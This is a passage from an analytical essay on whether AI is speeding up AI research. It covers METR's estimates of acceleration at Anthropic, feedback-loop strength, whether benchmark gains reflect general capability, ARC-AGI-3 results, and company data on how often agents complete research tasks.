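| System card of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
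| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

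Mowshowitz accepts that the results from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the results from internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, but only Anthropic and people it gives access to can test those models.

METR also has to date old and new models in the same way. Suppose it counted an internal model in October that customers would not receive until January, but dated older models by their release. At 15 points a year, the extra three months would add almost 4 points to the latest year's gain. METR can avoid this problem by dating all models by the end of their training.

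The estimated acceleration depends on the earlier rate as much as the recent one. If Anthropic's true earlier rate had been 20 AECI points a year instead of 15, the recent growth of 29 would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, and it suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that the 1.9 figure is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison with other developers less informative.

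AECI scores also come mainly from tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledges the acceleration may not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. METR also points out the opposite risk, because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

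### Why the public frontier has accelerated less

The public ECI record has risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5, roughly 1.3 times the earlier rate of 15, and even that acceleration is uncertain. If AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, something must explain why the frontier as a whole has sped up less.

Part of the reason may be that Anthropic was catching up, as Todd suspected in the spring. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the record when it came out in November 2025, and a year later Anthropic held the record. But if the two indexes have similar units, closing that gap explains only about 4 of the 29 points. The remaining 25 would still be about 1.7 times the earlier yearly gain.

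Mythos Preview's unusual size may explain another part of the difference. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that placed the model in a new class above Anthropic's Opus models. METR's finding about training compute and its evidence from later models are evidence against size as an explanation for the whole year. Size could still help explain the spring, since a company can do one exceptionally large training run without increasing its compute faster over the year.

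The same post raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's tests. The case for a real acceleration will be much stronger if Models 3 and 4, or models built from them, are released and score far above the public trend in outside evaluations, on tests that Anthropic didn't choose.

Imas and Garicano look for the explanation in the inputs to research instead of feedback from better models. METR's evidence rules out faster growth in training compute, but not every explanation of this kind, because a company can also speed up research by hiring more people, buying more practice tasks for reinforcement learning or spending more on experiments. METR saw some of the relevant data, but the public version leaves out much of what it learned.

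AI agents complicate the distinction because they are both a product of research and an input to it. Suppose a company gets twice as much research done by running ten times as many copies of the same model. AI has sped up research, but the company has to multiply its spending again to get another gain this way. If a new model instead does twice as much useful work for the same money, the gain comes from the model's greater capability. Both could count as acceleration "due to AI", but only the second is feedback from better models. METR's 80% would be easier to interpret if METR separated the two.

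### Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the speedup, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

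In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less clear, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

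METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so the public wording made an uncertain result sound definite. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

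In August, Anthropic lowered its confidence that research had not yet doubled in speed because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating, Benzinga (2026) reported. In early November, it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the redacted public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

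Her reading is reasonable but not certain. The policy compares the present pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate, which may be higher than the average METR used. If that rate was 15 points a year, the threshold is 30, just above METR's central estimate of 29, which has a confidence interval of about 22 to 42. This evidence can justify precautions even though it doesn't show which side of the threshold the company is on.

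### Why the share of work done by AI is not a speed

Anthropic also publishes measures of how much of its work AI does. According to Tom's Hardware, the company claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code and that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as before. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, results rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. None of these figures comes from an independent audit.

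How much AI speeds up a project depends on how long the rest of the work takes, as well as on the share of the work that AI speeds up. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former time, so it is only 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. Waiting for experiments reduces the gain further. If half of the calendar time goes to experiments that AI doesn't shorten, and the other half becomes 1.56 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.22 times as fast.

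The share of research that Claude leads has a similar weakness. If people complete the 74 projects they would have done anyway and Claude leads 26 more, the company completes 35% more projects than before. If Claude takes over 26 of the original 74 and people take on no new ones, output stays the same. Claude may also lead many small projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. The test on training code is even narrower, since a company's real code may already be close to the best its chips allow.

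A count of lines of code doesn't measure their quality, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the company's eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase is still very informative. He finds that if each line is as useful and concise as before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

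In a simple textbook model, the gain in research output from more code depends on the weight given to code, *a*. Output equals code raised to the power *a*, multiplied by all other work raised to the power 1 − *a*. If *a* is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. If *a* is one fifth, output rises by only about 50%. If half the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and output is 1.6 times as high in the first case and 1.3 times in the second. Even a correct estimate of a researcher's output would leave out delays caused by limited computing capacity.

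Employees report much larger gains than any of these calculations produce. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic ask more people, change how it framed the questions and offer finer answer options.

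In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with open-source developers and found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks now took the same developers 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less. Some participants reported very large speed-ups, but METR had found in the first study that such reports could be quite unreliable. The measured gains may be too low, because developers withheld some of the tasks that benefit most from AI.

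A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. If AI made about 55% of the work that limits progress 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's overall pace would double. Under the stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI makes labour four times as fast only if it helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

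### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Naam calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar judgement. If that multiple refers to the loop strength *r*, *r* was between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback that weak would eventually raise the pace of progress by 11% to 25% if other inputs kept growing as before.

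The next table puts METR's estimates into the same terms, on the assumptions that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, that Anthropic's other inputs kept growing at their usual rate, and that the new pace has settled.

| Acceleration at Anthropic | Acceleration due to AI | Loop strength *r* | Increase in *r* needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 0.24 | 4.1 times |
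| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

At the low end of METR's range, the feedback loop falls short of sustaining itself by about as much as Naam calculated. At the central estimate, the loop is at least twice as strong as he thought but still falls short. METR's report therefore weakens the claim that feedback is negligible, but it doesn't show that feedback can replace growth in compute and staff.

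The pace may not have settled, which could make the estimate of *r* too low or too high. In the third invented case above, the second step took 10 months, although the steps were approaching 6.6 months. If AI's contribution at Anthropic is still growing, the latest year understates the strength of the loop, and *r* could even be above 1. If the year included a one-off gain from catching up or from an unusually large model, *r* is lower than the table suggests.

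Those who expect rapid feedback disagree with Naam and Cunningham partly about how much a better model speeds up research as a whole. METR's report is the most direct evidence on that question and should raise estimates. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had previously expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A central estimate of about 1.7 for AI's share is well above that.

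The report has less evidence on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which matters just as much. If each step makes research 1.2 times as fast and the next step is 1.1 times as hard, *r* is 1.9 and progress accelerates by itself. If the next step is twice as hard, *r* is 0.26 and progress does not accelerate by itself. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but it watched one company for less than three months. Ideas can become much harder to find over several years without an obvious change in so short a time.

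Another disagreement is whether extra researchers can make up for limited computing capacity. If thousands of AI agents propose experiments but must share the same chips, most of those experiments will be delayed. The shortage matters less if the agents can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. METR found no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would block progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

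Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in 12 months. By a crude calculation, if every further gain of that size doubled the pace again, the next would take six months, the one after it three, and all later ones together another three, for a total of one year.

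This calculation requires a much stronger loop than the one in the middle of METR's range. It also gives the company less time at each successive step to add chips and staff. Computing capacity that grows fivefold a year grows only 2.2-fold during a six-month step and 1.5-fold during a three-month step. AI would have to make up the difference and also overcome the growing difficulty of each improvement.

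Results over the next year should help separate these possibilities. If feedback has raised Anthropic to a new steady pace, the AECI should gain about 29 points by October 2027. If the pace keeps doubling as in the crude calculation, the AECI would gain about 29 points by April and another 29 by July. Researchers would need harder tests to see this, because the benchmarks behind the AECI are increasingly saturated.

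## Whether gains on tests add up to general capability

If Anthropic's models gain another 29 AECI points in a year, they will be much better at the tasks behind the index. They will also be better at everything else only if improvement spreads widely beyond the tasks that people measure. The fourth premise of the argument assumes that it does. People who dispute that premise often mean something different by "general" than its defenders do.

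### Three meanings of "general"

"General capability" can describe a pattern in test scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as if a common factor lay behind all the results. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and called the factor general intelligence.

The word can also mean competence across most human occupations, including the many that no benchmark covers.

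*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs AI tests, uses "general" in a more demanding sense. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a model that could do every existing job would still fall short if it needed far more practice than a person to learn a new one.

A model can be general in one of these ways and not in the others. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on each of ten tests. One number per model predicts all 30 scores, but perhaps none of the models can do even one job. A company could train a model for 500 occupations one by one and find that it can't learn a 501st. And a model that quickly learns new games may lack the knowledge to work as an accountant.

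### How many scores one number can predict

Different tests rank models in similar orders, which is some evidence that gains are shared across skills. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A programming test is therefore nearly as useful as a second mathematics test for predicting how models rank in mathematics.

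Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability number for each model could reproduce its score on each benchmark. This number explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The exceptions differed by company. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the single number predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images.

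Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same question using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture the most variation in scores. The top combination captured about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is roughly an average of all the tests. The second combination captured much less and was only borderline significant. It gave higher scores to models that were good at operating software over many steps but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

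The common factor depends on what people have chosen to test. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a mathematics benchmark into two of similar difficulty would count mathematics twice, even though the models had answered the same questions. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field.

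Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another that year found only one. The blog says this is because such studies need tests that cover most relevant abilities, and nobody yet knows which tests would do that for AI.

### Why the common factor may not extend to untested work

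Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 3 to 12, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, and most of that link would disappear among children of the same age. Similarly, a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that, for this reason, correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks whose results span a wide range of release dates. Comparing models released within the same few months would be more informative, but few of them have results on the same tests.

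Even if scores on different tests were strongly correlated among models of the same age, the cause would still be unclear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

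An invented example shows why it is hard to distinguish these worlds using benchmark scores. A developer runs one project in each of 20 fields, and each project raises the score in its own field by 10 points. In the contingent world, each project leaves the scores in the other fields unchanged. In a world with a little sharing, each project also adds one point in every other field.

| | No sharing | One point of sharing |
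|---|---|---|
| Gain in each of the 20 fields | 10 points | 29 points |
| Gain in a field nobody worked on | 0 points | 20 points |
| Do the 20 scores rise together? | Yes | Yes |

The scores rise together in both cases, but the field nobody worked on improves only when gains are shared. If a tenth of each project's gain spills over to every other field, the same 20 projects produce nearly three times as much total improvement, because each field also benefits from the work on the other 19.

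Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic worked hard on programming agents, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even if training in one industry helped a great deal in others.

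A direct test would give models an unusual task and check whether their results followed the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests that leading models do badly on also get more attention, which could make failures seem more typical than they are.

Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers could add to training. In a contingent world, where developers would have to pay for each gain separately, capabilities would keep improving quite broadly, but general progress would depend even more on continued growth in investment and computing capacity.

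### Fields that improve at different speeds

The acceleration that began in 2024 is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The WeirdML test showed no acceleration. Much other work is hard to check automatically, such as a manager's handling of a dispute. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that automating a field with reasoning models also requires an underlying model that already has enough knowledge of the field.

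The foundation expects companies to automate the most profitable fields first, because collecting knowledge and building automatic checks is expensive. Developers can also train a model using another model's judgement of its answers. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expected this training to bring only a fixed gain.

METR also studied time horizons outside its usual mix of software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential growth there, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

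How much such a gap matters depends on whether horizons in the weaker fields grow as fast as those in the stronger ones. If they do, the weaker fields will reach the same level later. A field with horizons 100 times shorter than those in software is 6.6 doublings behind, so it would reach software's present level in two years if its horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or in just under four if they doubled every seven months. A thousandfold gap would take three years to close at the faster pace and almost six at the slower one.

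The gap between software and fields without automatic checks widens if horizons in those fields grow more slowly. If software horizons double every 3.6 months while those in another field double once a year, a hundredfold gap becomes about 2,500-fold after two years, even though the other field's horizons quadruple.

Competence across occupations requires more than the ability to complete long tasks in many fields. METR's tasks suit someone with little background knowledge, such as a new employee, while experienced professionals rely on past conversations and familiarity with a project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

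Even within METR's own set of tasks, performance is uneven. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. This fits Ruthenis's view that models' strengths are scattered, but it would also happen if some tasks of the same length were much harder than others.

### Whether some abilities need a new method

Ruthenis also argued that no known way of improving language models would be enough for artificial general intelligence. In his account, real agency means staying on target after a task has become far more complex than the patterns a system started with. He thought models were as bad at this as they had been in 2022. He expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought it would require few new insights.

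Other critics have long made related objections. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that AI systems need to learn a model of the physical world, and Marcus argues that they need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Ruthenis bases his case partly on a view of how inventions arise. Training a network is a continuous search, in which many tiny adjustments can each bring the system closer to its goal. He sees technological development as a discrete search, in which people jump from one design to another. On this view, gradually improving language models will not lead to general intelligence, just as gradually improving carriages did not lead to the aeroplane.

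The history of AI supports part of this view. The Transformer was a new design, and Gundlach and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct. But it combined ideas researchers had already developed for earlier networks, and its advantage grew with scale. A new design can therefore improve results gradually.

Reasoning models are a more recent case. Five years of ever larger pretraining led to little progress on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Scaling the existing method had failed, as Ruthenis would have predicted, but the missing method, reasoning before answering, came from work on the same kind of model. Researchers first got GPT-3 to write out intermediate steps by changing the prompt. OpenAI later developed an internal version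 and then trained the behaviour into o1.

Training has also made special methods unnecessary before. Epoch AI notes that models trained only to predict fairly unselected web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Its counterexample is AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. So there is good reason to distrust confident claims that an ability is out of reach, but the claim that training will produce a missing ability still needs evidence specific to that ability.

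*A Bear Case* predicted that later models, up to GPT-6, would bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps". One reader took it to list an AI completing a Pokémon game on its first attempt among the things that would change its author's mind, and another asked why that should require general intelligence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Pokémon is among the most thoroughly documented games on the internet, so this is limited evidence of learning. The same page reports that the model also beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which is better evidence because the game came out after the model's training data ended.

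Continual learning and original research are harder for current methods. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so during a task it learns only from what is in its input. Notes and longer inputs give it more to learn from, but it doesn't build up experience as an employee does over a year on one project.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem, and its Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Mathematicians had already posed both problems, and proofs can be checked. Ruthenis's doubt was about new paradigms, which have no such check. These results show that models can produce new mathematics, but not that they can decide which questions are worth asking.

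### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable objects so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. The mechanics of the 110 private games overlap little with those of the 25 public ones.

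The paper reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some people can solve each game, not that everyone can solve all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The scoring rewards learning with few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for that level is

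level score = (h / a)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total and the fifth contributes a third.

Under these rules, early progress barely raises the score. A model that finishes the first level of every game using four times as many actions as a human, and then gets stuck, scores 0.4%. The rules are less strict near the top, where a model that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline scores 63%.

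When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next releases scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Because early progress earns so few points, some of the improvement behind this jump may have built up gradually in earlier models.

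Some of the early failure came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

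ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets each model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a company designed for its own model, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses, including in TNW's own coverage. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

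Astra completed the games, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because it thought an AI would have to explore much more to solve the same game. Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans, in a compact code that it made up as it went along. In these small worlds, it built something like the explicit world model that critics said language models lacked.

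This is strong evidence against the claim that present methods can't learn unfamiliar environments at all. How far the result extends beyond such games depends partly on Astra's training, which outsiders can't inspect. Software can check whether a game has been won, so a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games for practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Keeping the test games private protects against memorised solutions, but less well against practice on thousands of similar games.

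ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Its definition of general intelligence requires the ability to learn any human skill, but the games cover a narrow range. They follow fixed rules, have definite goals and take a person around 20 minutes or less. They don't test whether a model can keep learning for months, cope with people who change their minds or choose a worthwhile goal in an open-ended situation. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

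Whether a model meets the requirement to learn "as efficiently as a human" also depends on which resource is measured. Astra beat the human baseline on number of actions, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers between $13 and $18.

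## Whether steady gains transform real work

Most jobs combine many kinds of task, and AI models learn to do some of them long before others. How much faster the whole job goes depends mainly on the part that people still have to do.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose AI does a share *f* of a job instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. The job then takes 1 − *f* of its former time, so

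speed = 1 / (1 − f)

| Share of the work AI does | Time left from a 100-hour job | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10% | 90 hours | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 50 hours | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 hours | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 hours | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 hours | 20 times |

In a 100-hour job, every ten percentage points of automation save ten hours. Going from zero to 10% makes the work only 11% faster, but going from 80% to 90% doubles its speed, because the remaining hours fall from 20 to 10. If models take over a job at a steady rate, an employer may notice little for years and then see output per worker rise steeply. But if a tenth of the job consists of meetings that a person must attend, the work can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the model gets at everything else.

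Checking the model's work reduces the time it saves. If AI does 90% of a 100-hour job but a person spends 12 minutes checking each hour's worth of its work, the job takes 10 + 18 = 28 hours and goes only 3.6 times as fast. If a more reliable model needs only 3 minutes of checking, the job takes 14.5 hours and goes 6.9 times as fast. The more reliable model nearly doubles the speed without taking over any new tasks. Employers also have to be willing to check less, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy won't persuade them by itself.

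The share in the formula is a share of working time. A model that completes 80% of a lawyer's tasks may save only 40% of her hours if the remaining tasks are the long ones, so she would work 1.7 times as fast instead of five times. The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. A researcher who can get an analysis in minutes may order 20 where she once ordered one, and the extra analyses could be worth more or less than the time saved.

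### Naam's comparison with company records

AI companies are a good place to look for these effects because their staff use the newest models heavily and much of the work is programming. In November 2026, Naam compared the tasks that AI completes inside two companies with a prediction based on benchmark scores. He made the prediction by converting each model's ECI score into an 80% time horizon, using the rule that every five points double the horizon.

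| Company | Task length at 80% success | Ratio of the ECI-based estimate to it | Estimate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment | 33 | about 9 hours |

Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company's data give directly, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools the agents used. He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

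For its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to read records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The sample was a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of the report.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may include much of the work that depends on judgement, so the published success rates could be too favourable to AI. The term "researcher" also covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

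OpenAI published an update in November, also titled *Research acceleration*. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Of the two companies, only OpenAI has data showing a change over time, because Google's data cover a single period.

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for running and serving models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

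Suppose a researcher divides her time equally among monitoring runs, launching them, analysing results and writing serving code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a 58% success rate for AI agents on analysis. If the agents' successes take her no time and their failures add no extra work, they do 49% of her work across the four tasks, and she finishes it about twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise her speed to 2.2 times its original level, and perfect serving code would raise it to 3.1 times. Further improvement at tasks AI already does well, such as monitoring, therefore adds little. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

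OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate relies on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but it is close to the bottleneck formula's result when AI completes about 40% of the work.

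### How much of the gap comes from the measurements

The two sides of the comparison differ in several ways, so a factor of 33 or 41 doesn't show that benchmarks overstate the models' ability by that much.

The companies' time estimates may assume an expert who knows the project and works up to ten times as fast as METR's outside engineers. That alone could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.3 at OpenAI, and from 41 to about 4.1 at Google. If the estimates instead assume an outside programmer like METR's, the whole gap remains. The benchmark times are also uncertain, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

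Ambiguous or impossible requests lower the success rate on tasks of every length, and they have a large effect on the 80% horizon. If one request in ten can't succeed, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. According to an earlier post by Naam, OpenAI's agents completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help between January and July, so impossible requests could make up at most about 14% of the total if they were equally common at every length. But longer requests may be vague more often, in which case this limit wouldn't apply to them.

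The average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the average would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every serving task, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise since March. But OpenAI's September report also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which could hide some of the models' progress.

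Success without help is also a strict standard. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Even a one-line correction would count as an intervention. A researcher who spends 15 minutes steering an agent through a six-hour task still saves nearly all of that time. However, TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of correction.

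Part of the gap probably comes from the messiness of real work, which METR's tasks mostly lack. Lee adds that workplace goals may change during a project and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR rates messiness on 16 factors, which hinder AI more than people, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

### Tests of open-ended work

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports two of the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

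These results show that current models have weak judgement, but not how fast it is improving. The number of useful evaluations can stay at zero while the proposals get better, just as a model can make progress in a game without finishing it. The tested work also resembles what AI researchers do every day, so the results are more relevant to Naam's comparison than to jobs such as accountancy.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. They gave AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to produce a paper. The answers were not in the agents' training data or on the internet. The original researchers reviewed both of the agents' papers and rejected them.

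The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious goals. Their own AI reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results. They stopped with more than half the budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the failures are informative because the agents could do the programming. More accurate programming would not have saved a project whose best idea an agent had dropped on the first day. In the bottleneck formula, choosing what to pursue is part of the remainder.

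### A delayed trend and a failed one

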